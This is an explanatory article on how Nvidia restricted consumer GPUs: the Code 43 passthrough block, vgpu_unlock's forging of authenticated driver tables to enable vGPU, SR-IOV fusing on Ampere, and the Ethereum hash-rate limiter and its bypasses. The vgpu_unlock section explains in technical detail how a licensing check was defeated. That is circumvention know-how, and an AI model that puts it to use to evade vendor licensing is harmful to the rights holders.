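A Red Hat employee had invented the technical solution three years earlier, and it was free, but the customer still couldn't get Red Hat's support for using it. This was because of Nvidia's relationship with Red Hat; the check in the driver could not have prevented it alone.

Xen users were also blocked for longer. A user on the forum for XCP-ng, a Xen-based product, argued in the thread *Hiding hypervisor from guest to prevent Nvidia Code 43* that hiding the hypervisor should be easy because KVM had done it years before. A developer replied that the change was far from trivial in Xen and would take months.

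By 2018 OpenStack, free software for running clouds, could hide KVM from virtual machines. *hide_hypervisor_id doesn't hide hyperv signature for Windows VMs* records a change to disguise the Hyper-V name as well, and explains that Nvidia's drivers would not work in Windows virtual machines without it. Anyone running an OpenStack cloud could now get around the block with a documented option.

### The reversal of March 2021

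Nvidia ended the block with driver 465.89 on 30 March 2021. It announced the change in a few lines near the end of a post mostly about new games. Virtual machine support was a beta feature for Windows 10 guests on Linux hosts. It covered every GeForce and Titan card the driver supported, which meant desktop cards from the Kepler generation (2012) onwards and laptop cards from Maxwell (2014) onwards.

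Nvidia set out the conditions in a support article, which Casas reproduced in full in *NVIDIA Officially Enables GPU Passthrough On GeForce Graphics Cards For Added Functionality*. A GeForce card could serve only one virtual machine, and Nvidia did not support SR-IOV on it. Customers who wanted several virtual machines to share one card would still need a Tesla, Quadro or RTX enterprise model. The host also needed its own GPU, although Techgage noted that the graphics built into an Intel processor would be enough. Nvidia said passthrough would benefit, for example, Linux users who wanted to play Windows games and game developers who wanted to test code on both Windows and Linux with one computer.

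Many users had been passing GeForce cards through to virtual machines for years. When one asked what was different, Kozicki (2021), who had shared the news on a passthrough mailing list, listed a commitment from Nvidia and no longer having to hide the hypervisor. The commitment also mattered to companies such as Unraid, whose product had already offered GeForce passthrough without Nvidia's approval. Unraid's *NVIDIA Adds Official Support for Virtualizing GeForce GPUs* (2021) welcomed the news, since customers would no longer have to worry that a driver update might break their virtual machines.

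Early tests gave mixed results. The day after the release, Kővágó's GTX 980 worked without either disguise, even though the guest was running Windows 8.1, which Nvidia hadn't promised to support. Two weeks later, Yen (2021) replied to Kővágó that a Windows 10 guest with a GTX 1050 Ti froze while installing the driver and then crashed repeatedly. The driver that Windows downloaded automatically worked normally.

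Other failures involved Quadro cards or Linux guests, which Nvidia's offer didn't cover, so they are weak evidence about whether Nvidia had kept its promise. In *No more code error 43*, a user of Qubes, a security-focused operating system based on Xen, wrote that a Kepler-generation Quadro still produced Code 43 with the new driver. In *Is NVIDIA Now Allows GeForce GPU Pass-Through For Windows VMs On Linux*, a thread on the XCP-ng forum, someone with a Quadro P400 had to reinstall the driver after every restart to clear the same error. Linux guests couldn't use the P400 at all.

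In August 2021, however, a user asked for help with a GTX 750 Ti that still gave Code 43, and suspected that the card was too old. Nvidia's offer should have covered it, because it belongs to the Maxwell generation. O'Callaghan (2021), in *gtx750 TI*, replied with the old remedy but added that it might no longer be necessary with the latest drivers. Nobody in these reports traced a failure to a surviving check, and Code 43 has too many other causes to be proof of one.

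### Possible reasons for the change

Nvidia's announcement and support article said what customers could now do, but not why Nvidia had blocked it before or why it had changed its mind, so any account of its reasons is inference. StorageReview thought the "beta" label was misleading and that Nvidia was "just ticking a box" to allow something the hardware had long been able to do. Kővágó's success with a seven-year-old card supports the claim about the hardware, since only the driver had changed.

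The block was protecting less revenue by 2021. Hobbyists had been able to avoid it for years, and OpenStack and Unraid had made avoiding it easier for larger customers. Officially supporting passthrough would therefore cost Nvidia few sales of professional cards. But that had been true for some time, so it explains why Nvidia could afford to drop the block, and is less helpful in explaining why it did so that spring.

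Competition might help explain the timing. AMD already allowed passthrough on its gaming cards, as PC Gamer's *It's now easier to switch to Linux and play your PC games* (2021) pointed out. But many AMD cards had the reset bug, which could stop a card from starting properly when its virtual machine restarted. Kővágó still expected to buy AMD next, partly because of rumours that its newest generation had fixed the bug. The Qubes user was ready to replace an AMD card that had the bug with an Nvidia one if Code 43 was really gone. If AMD was about to lose its main disadvantage for these buyers, Nvidia had a reason to remove Code 43. However, two hobbyists are weak evidence, and graphics cards were so scarce in 2021 that Nvidia had little need to win more customers.

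The change let GeForce owners use a card in one virtual machine, which is what a gamer needs. Nvidia still reserved sharing a card among many virtual machines for its professional and data-centre models. Companies that provide virtual desktops to their staff usually want that feature, and it is the part of virtualisation for which businesses would pay most. The likeliest explanation is that the passthrough block had become a nuisance to gamers and was no longer needed to separate them from those businesses.

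## How did vgpu_unlock make consumer cards pass as data-centre cards?

By the time Nvidia dropped the passthrough block in March 2021, a free tool called vgpu_unlock was already enabling vGPU on many older cards where Nvidia didn't support it. According to Open-IOV's *VGPU Unlock*, the tool's creator is Jonathan Johansson, who publishes on GitHub as DualCoder.

The project's documentation, *vgpu_unlock* (2021), began on 28 January 2021 and gained an explanation of the method on 21 February. The tool became better known in April, when the technology video channel Level1Techs showed it to paying subscribers and mentioned "some pitfalls".

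Johansson's premise was that some GeForce and Quadro cards "share the same physical chip" as a Tesla card that supports vGPU, so only software prevented them from supporting it too. For example, the GeForce RTX 2080 Ti and the Quadro RTX 6000 both use the TU102 chip, but Nvidia supported vGPU only on the Quadro. *vGPU_Unlock Wiki* (Shah, 2021) listed the supported models that vgpu_unlock could imitate.

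| Model with official vGPU support | Chip | Cards the tool could unlock |
|---|---|---|
| Tesla M10 | GM107 (four per card) | Most first-generation Maxwell cards |
| Tesla M60 | GM204 (two per card) | Most second-generation Maxwell cards |
| Tesla P40 | GP102 | Most Pascal cards |
| Tesla V100 | GV100 | Titan V and Quadro GV100 |
| Quadro RTX 6000 | TU102 | Most Turing cards |

Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's Virtualization Unlocked On Gaming GPUs via Hack* estimated that the tool could save some users thousands of dollars. It attributed part of the high price of official support to the cost of testing vGPU with the makers of professional applications. But Nvidia had already done this testing for the Tesla cards, and users of unlocked GeForce cards could benefit from it.

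### The first check

To use vGPU, the host needs a special version of Nvidia's driver, which includes a kernel module and two background services. The services manage the virtual GPUs, but they can't communicate with the card directly, so they get information about it from the kernel module.

After the computer starts, the first service queries the kernel module for the installed cards and uses each card's device ID to check whether that model supports vGPU. If it does, the service registers the card with Linux, and the owner can then create virtual GPUs on it and assign them to virtual machines. When one of those virtual machines starts, the second service also queries the kernel module about the card.

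vgpu_unlock ran both services under a small script that intercepted the kernel module's replies. The script replaced the GeForce card's device ID with that of a supported model. Where a service asked outright whether the card could run vGPU, the script changed the answer to yes.

Both services then ran exactly as Nvidia had written them. Passthrough users had done much the same when they hid the hypervisor from Nvidia's driver, and in both cases a digital signature on the program would have made no difference. The device ID was a plain number passed from one program on the owner's computer to another, and neither service could check whether something had changed it on the way.

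vgpu_unlock defeated the first check by replacing one device ID with another, which is all that Tom's Hardware described it as doing. That would not have been enough by itself, because the altered replies affected only the services. The kernel module, which had supplied the true replies, still had to set up the virtual GPU.

### The second check

Before doing so, the kernel module made its own check, which was much more elaborate. *vgpu_unlock* describes it in roughly these steps:

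1. The module reads two 128-bit numbers from the card. The project called them the "magic value" and the "key value".
2. It looks for the magic value in two tables stored in the driver, one for models that support vGPU and one for models that don't.
3. The matching entry contains some encrypted data and an authentication code, which is a short number calculated from the data and a secret key.
4. The module recalculates the authentication code, using the key value from the card as the secret. If the two codes match, it decrypts the data with the same key.
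5. The decrypted data contains a device ID, which has to belong to a model that supports vGPU.

If any step failed, the module refused to create the virtual GPU and returned the error "Call not supported".

Nvidia doesn't appear to have explained this design, but it may have stopped some simpler attacks. The owner of the GTX 690 had turned it into a Quadro by changing the device ID that the card reported. Here, the module took the ID from a table entry, which it chose using a different number, so a false ID from the card might have had no effect. That depends on how the card produced the magic value, which the project's contributors didn't know. They wrote that the module carried out "some magical operations" before reading the two numbers, and that they didn't really know what these did.

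Keeping the key on the card also meant that someone with only the driver couldn't read the encrypted table entries or calculate a valid code for an altered one. Someone with a suitable card, however, could get the key the same way the driver did.

### Forging an entry

In early 2021, Nvidia supplied most of its Linux kernel module as closed, precompiled code. The rest came as source code, because it had to match the owner's version of Linux. The owner's computer compiled this open part and linked it to the closed part. The closed part relied on functions in the open part for basic jobs, including reading from the card.

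vgpu_unlock added its own code to the open part. This code watched the closed part's reads from the card and kept copies of the magic value and the key value as they went past. Once it had both, it found the tables in the computer's memory and used the key to verify and decrypt the card's entry, just as Nvidia's code would. It then replaced the device ID with that of a supported model, encrypted the data again and calculated a new authentication code. Finally, it put the new entry into the table of models that support vGPU. The tables were normally read-only, so the project had also changed the way the module was put together to make them writable.

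Nvidia's closed code then ran its check as usual. It found the magic value in the right table, the authentication code was correct, and the decrypted data contained the ID of a supported model.

vgpu_unlock didn't have to break any cryptography. Nvidia used AES-128 for encryption and HMAC-SHA256 for authentication codes, which are both widely used and have no known practical break. It calculated the authentication code from the encrypted data, as recommended by CS 161's *Message Authentication Codes (MACs)*, part of a textbook from the University of California, Berkeley. The textbook also recommends separate keys for encryption and authentication, but Nvidia used one key for both. Separate keys wouldn't have stopped vgpu_unlock, because the module would have had to read them through the same functions, and vgpu_unlock could have copied both.

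### Why the authentication code didn't help

The codes in Nvidia's tables are message authentication codes, or MACs. The sender of a message calculates a code from the message and a secret key, then sends the code with the message. The recipient, who has the same key, repeats the calculation. If the two codes differ, the message has changed on the way.

In a toy version, record 2 means "GeForce, no vGPU", record 5 means "Tesla, vGPU allowed", and the secret key is 71. The code for a record is the remainder when its number times the key is divided by 101. For record 2, 2 × 71 = 142, which leaves a remainder of 41, so the driver's table contains the pair (2, 41). The driver reads the key from the card, does the same calculation, gets 41 and accepts the record.

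Now the owner changes the 2 to a 5 and leaves the code alone. The driver multiplies 5 by 71 to get 355, which leaves a remainder of 52. The table still has 41, so the driver rejects the record. An owner who didn't know the key would have to guess the right code, but one who has watched the driver read the key, 71, can calculate the code and put (5, 52) in the table. The driver again calculates 52 and accepts the record.

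This formula is far too weak for real use, because anyone could work out the key from one record and its code. With HMAC, someone who has seen any number of records and their codes still can't produce a valid code for a new record without the key. vgpu_unlock had the key, so it could produce valid codes despite HMAC's strength.

All message authentication codes (MACs) share this weakness. *Message Authentication Codes MAC*, from the US standards agency NIST, specifies that the sender and the recipient must both have the secret key, and NIST's draft guidance on managing keys notes that the same key both generates and validates a MAC. Anyone who can read the key used to verify a record can therefore also forge one. A MAC is useful when the sender and recipient trust each other and want to detect interference by somebody else. In Nvidia's case, the recipient was a driver running on a computer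 owned by the person Nvidia wanted to stop, and that computer handled the key each time the driver made the check.

Giving every card a different key would not have stopped GeForce owners from unlocking vGPU. Katz's *Defining Digital Signatures* considers a similar arrangement, in which a company sends software updates to several customers. If they all share one key, any customer can forge an update that the others will accept. Separate keys prevent this, although the company then has to calculate a separate authentication code for each customer. Each customer can still forge an update that appears valid on their own computer, but this hardly matters for updates, since few customers have a reason to do it. But a GeForce owner who wanted vGPU needed to deceive only their own computer, and had the key for its card.

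### How a signature differs

Public-key signatures remove the need for a shared secret. The sender creates signatures with a private key and publishes a related public key, which can only verify them. According to course notes from Rutgers University, Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman proposed the idea in 1976, and Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman developed a working system, RSA, a year later. The notes use software distribution as their example because it needs one signer and any number of verifiers, with "no secret on any of the verifying machines".

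RSA also works with very small numbers. Suppose Nvidia publishes the numbers 3 and 33 and keeps the number 7 private. To sign a record, Nvidia raises it to the power of 7, divides by 33 and keeps the remainder. Record 2 becomes 128, which leaves 29, so the table contains (2, 29). To verify the signature, the driver cubes it and again keeps the remainder after dividing by 33. The cube of 29 is 24,389, which leaves 2. This matches the record, so the driver accepts it.

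The owner can see the record, the signature and the public numbers 3 and 33, which are all the driver uses. To forge a Tesla record, the owner needs a signature whose cube leaves a remainder of 5 when divided by 33. Nvidia can calculate this signature directly because it knows the secret number 7. It raises 5 to the power of 7 to get 78,125, which leaves a remainder of 14 when divided by 33. The owner doesn't know the 7 and has to find 14 some other way.

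With numbers this small, the owner could try every possibility. A typical real system replaces 33 with a number about 617 digits long, made by multiplying two large primes, and there is no known practical way to find the signature without the private key. Real systems also apply the calculation to a carefully prepared digest of the record, not the record itself. Even in the toy version, though, watching the driver verify a signature doesn't help the owner forge a record, whereas the owner could learn how to forge one by watching the driver check a MAC.

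### What would a signature have fixed?

If Nvidia had signed its table entries, vgpu_unlock's forgery would have failed. Its code could still have read every entry and copied every number that the module used, but it could not have produced a valid entry with a different device ID without the private key, which would never have left Nvidia.

Signatures would have protected the table, but not the code that verified them. That code would have been in the kernel module, which vgpu_unlock already rebuilt with extra code, so the owner could have made the module skip the check or accept every signature. The check would have been harder to find because Nvidia's code was closed, but users had found and changed a similar check in the closed encoding library. Owners wouldn't have this difficulty with the newer open-source module, which Nvidia tells advanced users how to build.

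The owner could also have kept the verification but replaced Nvidia's public key. Anyone can generate a pair of keys, as the Rutgers notes point out, so the owner could have signed a false entry with a new private key and given the driver the matching public key. Alternatively, the code could have let the module verify a genuine entry and then changed the device ID in memory.

Another possible attack was to replay a real Tesla's magic value, without changing the tables or the verifying code. The tables could contain only magic values that Nvidia knew when it compiled the driver, so they presumably identified models or chips rather than individual cards. If so, someone with a real Tesla could have recorded its value, and code in the open part of the module could have supplied it in place of the GeForce card's. The module would then have found a genuine Tesla entry with a valid signature. Katz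 notes that signatures, like MACs, need separate protection against this kind of replay.

Signatures work well in their usual role, where the owner of the computer that checks them wants to catch fakes. In the Rutgers example, a customer downloads an update from a server that might send a fake, and wants their computer to reject it if it does. With vgpu_unlock, the computer's owner wanted the check to give the wrong result. No choice of cryptography can make up for that, so the check has to run somewhere the owner can't change it.

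Moving only the check into the card might not have been enough either. If the card had verified its own entry and reported to the driver whether vGPU was allowed, the owner could have changed that answer on its way to the driver, just as vgpu_unlock changed the replies to the background services. To enforce the limit, the card would have had to block some of the work that vGPU needs. That was probably difficult on the generations that vgpu_unlock supported, because Nvidia's software on the host divided up those cards.

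### What could an unlocked card do?

Shah suggested using an unlocked GeForce card to give friends virtual machines for gaming, or to run Windows programs on a Linux computer. But an unlocked card was less reliable than one that Nvidia supported.

The main requirement in the early documentation for *vgpu_unlock* was that the card use the same chip as a Tesla with vGPU support. By April 2021, the card only had to be of the same generation as a supported model, although the documentation still recommended the same chip for the best results and warned that the tool wasn't designed for low-end cards. A close match matters because the driver operates the disguised card as if it were the data-centre model, and any difference between the two can cause trouble.

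Ecosyste.ms' *DualCoder/vgpu_unlock issues and pull requests* lists several problems that look like examples of this. One user couldn't get a GTX 1050 Ti, a cheap Pascal card, to work as a Tesla P40. Another reported a memory limit when a Tesla M40 with 24 GB passed as a Tesla M60, which has 8 GB for each of its two chips. The M40 is itself a data-centre card, so Nvidia's restriction evidently affected some expensive models as well as cheap ones. The longest discussion in the list, with 64 comments, was about the M40.

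The tool worked only on Linux hosts with KVM, so it was no use to companies whose virtual machines ran on VMware. Shah added that it could unlock several cards in one computer only if they were all the same model. The tool also failed on Ampere cards, although Tom's Hardware had listed an Ampere chip among those supported.

Owners with only one graphics card couldn't use it for the host's display under the vGPU driver, because Nvidia had designed vGPU for cards with no screen attached. Volunteers solved this with a "merged driver" that combined the vGPU software with the normal GeForce driver. Shah warned that the virtual machines might then slow down while the host was using the card, and wasn't sure whether the host could use it for general computing.

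The most serious fault for professional users was in OpenGL, an older graphics interface that Shah described as most common in professional software. Nvidia's virtual GPU types include one for office work and one for workstations. On unlocked cards, OpenGL didn't seem to work with the workstation type in any vGPU driver series newer than R440. It worked with the office type, but was somewhat unstable.

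Shah's two remedies were to stay on the R440 drivers or to make the virtual GPU appear to the virtual machine as an ordinary Quadro, which also required an older driver. The second remedy gave very good OpenGL performance, but the virtual machine lost access to CUDA and OpenCL, the two main systems for using a GPU for general computing. An engineering firm that needed both graphics and computing would have had trouble with either remedy. Nvidia had designed and priced vGPU partly for such firms, so the tool's faults helped protect Nvidia's revenue even though the lock had failed.

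After Johansson's first version, volunteers kept the method working on older cards. Open-IOV mentions several later copies of the project that were faster and more up to date, including one written in Rust. A volunteer published a patch for version 15.0 of Nvidia's vGPU driver within two days of its release. According to the accompanying guide, *NVIDIA vGPU with the GRID 15.0 driver*, the patch worked with most consumer cards, and the guide's author had tested it on an RTX 2080 Ti.

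Shah wrote in the documentation that nobody should use vgpu_unlock in a production environment, meaning for a service that customers or staff depend on, and the project came with no warranty. A business using it would also have had no claim on Nvidia's support, which is part of what the vGPU licence pays for.

Unlocking a card didn't supply that licence. Nvidia sells different licences for different types of virtual GPU, and each virtual machine has to obtain its licence from a server the customer runs. Shah instructed users to apply for Nvidia's 90-day trial and set up this server in the normal way. Anyone who continued legitimately after the trial would save the price of a data-centre card but still have to pay for the software. Some users asked the project how to avoid the licence as well, and Shah acknowledged in a disclaimer that people could use the tool to avoid costs.

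## What happened when Nvidia moved restrictions into firmware and silicon?

vgpu_unlock worked on most cards from the Maxwell, Pascal and Turing generations, but not on GeForce cards from Ampere, the generation that followed in 2020. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have documented it working on a consumer card from Ampere or any later generation. In 2021 Nvidia also began limiting how fast its new Ampere cards could mine cryptocurrency. It said this limiter involved the chip and the card's firmware as well as the driver, yet the limiter failed within three weeks of the first cards going on sale.

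### Why vgpu_unlock stopped at Ampere

On Ampere and later cards, vGPU relies on SR-IOV. Virtuozzo's *Preparing nodes for GPU virtualization* explains that this feature lets a card split its physical function, the ordinary device that the host's driver operates, into several virtual functions. When the computer starts, the card reports its SR-IOV support and the number of virtual functions it can provide. The host enables some of them, and the card then appears as that many extra devices, each with its own registers. The hypervisor can assign each one to a different virtual machine, which then sends most of its work directly to the card.

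According to Virtuozzo, Nvidia's software still builds each virtual GPU, on top of a virtual function on Ampere and later cards and on top of the physical function on older ones. Cozystack's *NVIDIA vGPU for Virtual Machines* (2026) seems to put the change a generation later, at Ada. Both accounts can be right, because Ampere cards appear to combine virtual functions in hardware with the older software interface, which Nvidia then dropped for later cards.

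With Turing cards, Nvidia's host software divided the card into virtual GPUs, so vgpu_unlock only had to give that software the device ID of a supported model. With an Ampere card, the same trick would lead the software to request virtual functions, and a false device ID can't create those if the card has none.

In 2021, Tom's Hardware and Notebookcheck both listed an Ampere chip as supported. Notebookcheck's *Hack allows unlocking GPU virtualization functionality on consumer NVIDIA cards* listed GA102, the chip in the RTX 3090. It credited its list to the GitHub page for *vgpu_unlock*, so the mistake probably came from an entry that the developers had added before they had a working card. The project's documentation described Ampere support as "currently a work in progress".

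That work did not get far. Shah reported that by December 2021 the volunteers could create a virtual GPU on an RTX 3090 and give it to a virtual machine, but the virtual machine crashed with a blue screen as soon as the driver inside it started. Shah thought support for Ampere was unlikely. Ecosyste.ms lists a user's report to the project of a similar-sounding blue screen on an RTX 3080. Another user's RTX 3090 produced the same error code that the kernel module returned when an attempt to create a virtual GPU failed because the card was unsupported.

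The crash fits the idea that the card lacked working virtual functions but doesn't prove it. Shah didn't explain how the volunteers had got as far as creating a virtual GPU. They may have made Nvidia's software fall back on the method for older cards, or their disguise may have been incomplete in some other way.

Later sources are more definite about the result. A newer version of the community's documentation, *How does vGPU work?*, lists the consumer equivalents of the GA102-based RTX A6000 as "None (don't expect any)". *NVIDIA vGPU on Proxmox*, a guide by a volunteer who maintains patches for the unlocked driver, warns in capital letters that RTX 30 and 40 series cards will not work. This volunteer had produced patches for eight releases of Nvidia's vGPU software, so the community evidently still had the skill and patience to keep older cards working. Users wanted newer cards to work too,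 and requests for help with the RTX 3060, 3070 Ti and 4090 were still open in 2024.

One source, *Enable vGPU on Consumer Cards (Proxmox 8.0)*, contradicts this by listing RTX 30 and 40 series cards as compatible. The rest of its list matches the volunteer's guide almost word for word, down to the exception for the GTX 970, so its author probably copied the list and misread the warning about newer cards. It is not good evidence that anyone has run vGPU on these cards. In *SR-IOV on NVIDIA 40x0 or 50x0?*, a thread on the Linux Containers forum, someone asked whether anybody was using SR-IOV on recent GeForce cards, and neither person who replied knew of a case.

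### Firmware or fuses?

The RTX 3090 and the RTX A6000 both use the GA102 chip, and Nvidia supports vGPU on the A6000. The chip's design must therefore include the circuits for SR-IOV, and something stops the RTX 3090 from using them.

Shah thought that the video BIOS, the start-up firmware stored on the card, "most likely" disabled SR-IOV on models without official vGPU support. A commenter on the Linux Containers forum remembered reading that Nvidia had "physically fused off" the function on every generation after the RTX 20 series. A fuse is a tiny element in the chip that the manufacturer can set once, at the factory, and that no later change to software or firmware can reset. Chip makers commonly use fuses to disable faulty or unwanted parts of a chip.

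Neither claim comes from anyone who had examined the chip, and the person who made the second said it was from memory. The user who raised the question in *vGPU for consumer hardware* never got an answer.

Some indirect evidence suggests that firmware plays a part. In *Does mobile version of A5000 support vGPU?*, the owner of a professional Ampere laptop tried to enable SR-IOV with an Nvidia utility that switches a card to a mode without displays. The utility warned that it would update the board's firmware, then reported that the laptop's chip did not support the new mode and did not attempt the switch. Firmware therefore seems to control how a card with vGPU support is set up, but this doesn't show that different firmware would be enough to enable vGPU on a card without that support.

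A restriction enforced only by the video BIOS would depend on Nvidia's digital signature. Nvidia began checking signatures on this firmware with the Maxwell generation, when it added a security processor to the chip to stop cards from starting with unauthorised firmware, according to TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA BIOS Signature Lock Broken, vBIOS Modding and Crossflash Enabled* (2023). In August 2023 two hobbyists independently released tools that bypassed the checks. The tools were less powerful on newer cards. HotHardware's *NVIDIA's GeForce GPU BIOS Signature Lock Finally Defeated By New Modding Tools* reported that owners of Ampere and Ada cards could only install existing firmware from another card, not modified firmware.

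Since then, an RTX 3090 owner could in principle have tried firmware from a card that supports vGPU, such as the A6000. Nobody has reported success in more than three years, which counts slightly in favour of fuses. The evidence is weak because the A6000 has twice as much memory as the RTX 3090, and of a different type, so its firmware might not start the RTX 3090.

The GSP, the processor that now manages Nvidia's chips from inside the card, was probably not what stopped the RTX 3090 in 2021. Even in late 2022, Nvidia's list of cards that used it by default included only data-centre models, and owners could still turn it off with a driver setting.

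Whichever explanation is right, the host's owner couldn't restore SR-IOV by changing the data one piece of software passed to another. Fuses would disable it for the life of the chip, while firmware would disable it only until someone found a way to run a modified version.

### A limiter for Ethereum mining

People who mine cryptocurrency earn coins by repeating a calculation called a hash as fast as they can. A card's hash rate is usually given in millions of hashes per second (MH/s). In early 2021, Ethereum was the most popular currency to mine on graphics cards, and an RTX 3090 could earn about $15 a day. Miners were buying cards in bulk, and gamers often couldn't find one in shops.

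On 18 February 2021, Nvidia announced that the RTX 3060, due a week later at $329, would mine Ethereum at about half its normal speed. The drivers would detect "specific attributes" of Ethereum's mining algorithm and reduce the hash rate, according to Nvidia's announcement, *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine* (Wuebbling, 2021). Nvidia also introduced a separate range for miners, the CMP cards, which had no display outputs.

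This was another attempt to separate two groups of customers who wanted the same chip. Miners had good reason to resist it. Smith and Cutress (2021), in *NVIDIA Nerfs Ethereum Hash Rate & Launches CMP Dedicated Mining Hardware*, compared the planned CMP cards with existing GeForce models. The fastest CMP card would mine at 86 MH/s using 320 watts, while an RTX 3080 mined at 98 MH/s using 224 watts. Miners could also resell used GeForce cards to gamers, who would have no use for a CMP card because it couldn't drive a screen.

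Smith and Cutress expected the limiter not to last long because it was in the driver. Miners would have to defeat only one driver version, which they could then keep using on every RTX 3060. They also pointed out that Nvidia could not limit the cards it had already sold, because owners could keep their existing drivers.

Nvidia replied that the limiter was "not just a driver thing". Bryan Del Rizzo, its head of public relations for GeForce, wrote on Twitter that a "secure handshake" between the driver, the chip and the card's firmware prevented the limiter's removal. *Cryptominers have already cracked Nvidia's RTX 3060 hash rate limiter* quotes a fuller statement that Nvidia gave PC Gamer, which began, "End users cannot remove the hash limiter from the driver."

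Nvidia did not publish the details of the handshake. Smith (2021), in *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle*, understood it to rely on signature checks for both the firmware and the driver. If so, removing the mining detection from the driver would have invalidated the driver's signature, and the card would have detected the change. That would have been an improvement on the encoding cap and the first vGPU checks, where nothing on the card verified the software on the host.

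### Nvidia's own driver removed it

The first claims that miners had beaten the limiter were mistaken. Tyson (2021) explained in *Nvidia GeForce 470.05 driver kills RTX 3060 hash rate limiter* that in some cases they had been mining Ravencoin, a different currency. The limiter detected only Ethereum mining.

In the second week of March, Nvidia released a test driver, version 470.05, to software developers and people testing early versions of Windows. The Japanese site PC Watch reported that an RTX 3060 could mine at full speed with this driver and a special version of the card's firmware. Andreas Schilling of the German site Hardwareluxx then tested different combinations, and the special firmware turned out to be unnecessary. The card ran at 21.7 MH/s with the normal driver and firmware, 35 MH/s with the test driver and special firmware, and 41 MH/s with the test driver and normal firmware.

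Legit Reviews' *Mistake Enables Full GeForce RTX 3060 ETH Mining* reports almost the same result on another RTX 3060, which went from just under 22 to just under 42 MH/s when the reviewers changed only the driver. With its memory overclocked, the card reached 50.2 MH/s. At that speed it would earn about $5.35 a day after electricity and pay for itself in 62 days. At 22 MH/s, with the same prices and electricity costs, it would have taken about five months, so the limiter made the card a much worse investment for miners but still a viable one.

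Nvidia confirmed the mistake within a day or so. Del Rizzo told TechRadar that the driver "inadvertently included code used for internal development" (*Did Nvidia just unlock RTX 3060 cryptomining by mistake?*). Nvidia withdrew the driver, but HotHardware reported that other websites were already offering copies (*NVIDIA Confirms GeForce RTX 3060 ETH Mining Limiter Was Accidentally Deactivated*).

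Smith explained that the handshake hadn't helped because Nvidia had made and signed driver 470.05, so the card accepted it. A signature shows who produced the software, but not whether they meant to release it. The driver also had no expiry date and Nvidia had no way to take it back, so miners could keep using it indefinitely.

Tyson reported that the driver removed the limiter from only one card per computer. Smith mentioned that a check on the width of the card's connection to the computer also remained. Large miners often attach many cards to one computer through narrow connections, because mining moves little data, so this check would catch them without affecting an ordinary gaming PC. Big mining businesses were also thought to prefer Linux, and the test driver was for Windows. The mistake therefore mostly helped people with one or two cards.

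### From half speed to full speed

AleksandarK reported in *NVIDIA to Introduce a New GeForce RTX 3060 GPU SKU* that Nvidia was preparing a new version of the RTX 3060 with a working limiter. In May 2021 Nvidia extended the limiter to new RTX 3080, 3070 and 3060 Ti cards, which were to ship from the end of the month. Wuebbling said in *A Further Step to Getting GeForce Cards into the Hands of Gamers* that the boxes would carry the label "Lite Hash Rate", or LHR, and that cards already bought would not change. HEXUS's *Nvidia announces GeForce RTX 30 series LHR graphics cards* noted that Nvidia didn't mention any change to the limiter since its failure in March.

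This second version held up better. Its first known setback came in August, when a new release of the mining program NBMiner raised limited cards from 50 per cent of full speed to 68–70 per cent, according to TechPowerUp's *NBMiner Update Restores up to 70% Mining Performance of NVIDIA LHR GPUs* (2021).

According to Sophos, a criminal group called Lapsus$ said in early 2022 that it had stolen internal data from Nvidia, and it demanded a firmware update to remove the hash rate limiter from every RTX 30 series card. According to PC Gamer's *Hacker group threatens to release bypass of Nvidia's hash rate limiter*, the group threatened to sell or release schematics, drivers and information about Falcon, Nvidia's family of on-chip security processors. PC Gamer could not confirm suggestions that the group was already selling a way around the second version of the limiter.

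NiceHash, a Slovenian company that runs a market for mining power, announced a complete bypass of Nvidia's LHR mining limit on 7 May 2022 (絵踏, 2022). It worked only on Windows and only for Ethereum's algorithm (Mann, 2022). NiceHash did not reveal its method, presumably so that Nvidia couldn't block it. There is no known evidence that it used the stolen data.

The table compares NiceHash's expected hash rates, in MH/s, with those Smith and Cutress gave for the same models before Nvidia limited them. The two middle columns are calculated from the percentages above, and NiceHash's figures are for cards with tuned settings.

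| Card | Without a limiter, February 2021 | Limited to 50% | NBMiner at 70%, August 2021 | NiceHash, May 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 3080 (10 GB) | 98 | 49 | 69 | 98 |
| RTX 3070 | 62 | 31 | 43 | 60 |
| RTX 3060 Ti | 60 | 30 | 42 | 60 |

Two newer models, the RTX 3050 and the 12 GB RTX 3080, had a third version of the limiter. NiceHash recovered 90 per cent of their mining speed later in May, according to Tom's Hardware's *NiceHash Announces 90% LHRv3 Unlock for RTX 3050 and 3080 12GB*. A reader replied that NBMiner had done the same more than a week earlier. The reader also pointed out that Nvidia had never limited the RTX 3090 or 3090 Ti, its most expensive GeForce cards, so a miner could always get full speed by paying more.

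The limiter lost most of its purpose in September 2022, when Ethereum switched to proof of stake, which doesn't need miners. The next month, *Nvidia Allegedly Restores Mining Performance On GeForce RTX 30 LHR GPUs* (Shilov, 2022) reported that Nvidia's latest drivers, 522.25 for Windows and 520.56.06 for Linux, no longer applied it. The release notes didn't mention the change. TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Removes Hashrate Limiter for RTX 30-series LHR GPUs* (2022) reported that an owner of an RTX 3080 Ti, a model Nvidia had never sold without the limiter, measured 112 MH/s, about twice the usual speed. Guru3D's *In the latest driver, NVIDIA removes the hashrate limiter* cited a test in which the newer version of the RTX 3060 reached 47 MH/s.

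Nvidia had therefore built even the later cards so that a software update could restore their full hash rate, which means that nothing permanent in the chip was limiting it. The update may have worked entirely on the host, or the driver package may have included new signed firmware for the card.

The limiter partly worked for Nvidia. A miner who bought a limited RTX 3080 at the start of June 2021 and installed each improvement as soon as it appeared would have run the card at half speed for two and a half months, at 70 per cent for almost nine months and at full speed for the last four. By the time Ethereum mining ended, the card would have done about three-quarters of the work of an unlimited one. Shilov thought that the limiter had "somewhat" reduced the cards' appeal to miners. It is unknown how many more cards reached gamers as a result.

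### What made the two restrictions different?

Nvidia could permanently disable SR-IOV on every GeForce card at the factory without making the cards worse for their intended buyers, because games don't use it. The card then has no check to make while it is running, so the host has no check to influence.

Nvidia couldn't disable mining in the same way. Ethereum mining depends on fast memory and ordinary arithmetic, which games also need at full speed, so the limiter had to recognise when someone was using them to mine. In a comment below Smith and Cutress's article, Billy Tallis wrote that Nvidia's difficult problem was working out when to apply the lock, rather than making it secure. He contrasted this with Intel's limits on overclocking. Telling what a program is for is harder than measuring clock speed, which a processor can do easily.

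If such a limiter looks for a very specific pattern, miners may be able to change their software enough to avoid it, but looking for a broader one will slow down other people's programs. Miners control their own software, so they can test as many versions as they like and see immediately from the hash rate whether a change has worked.

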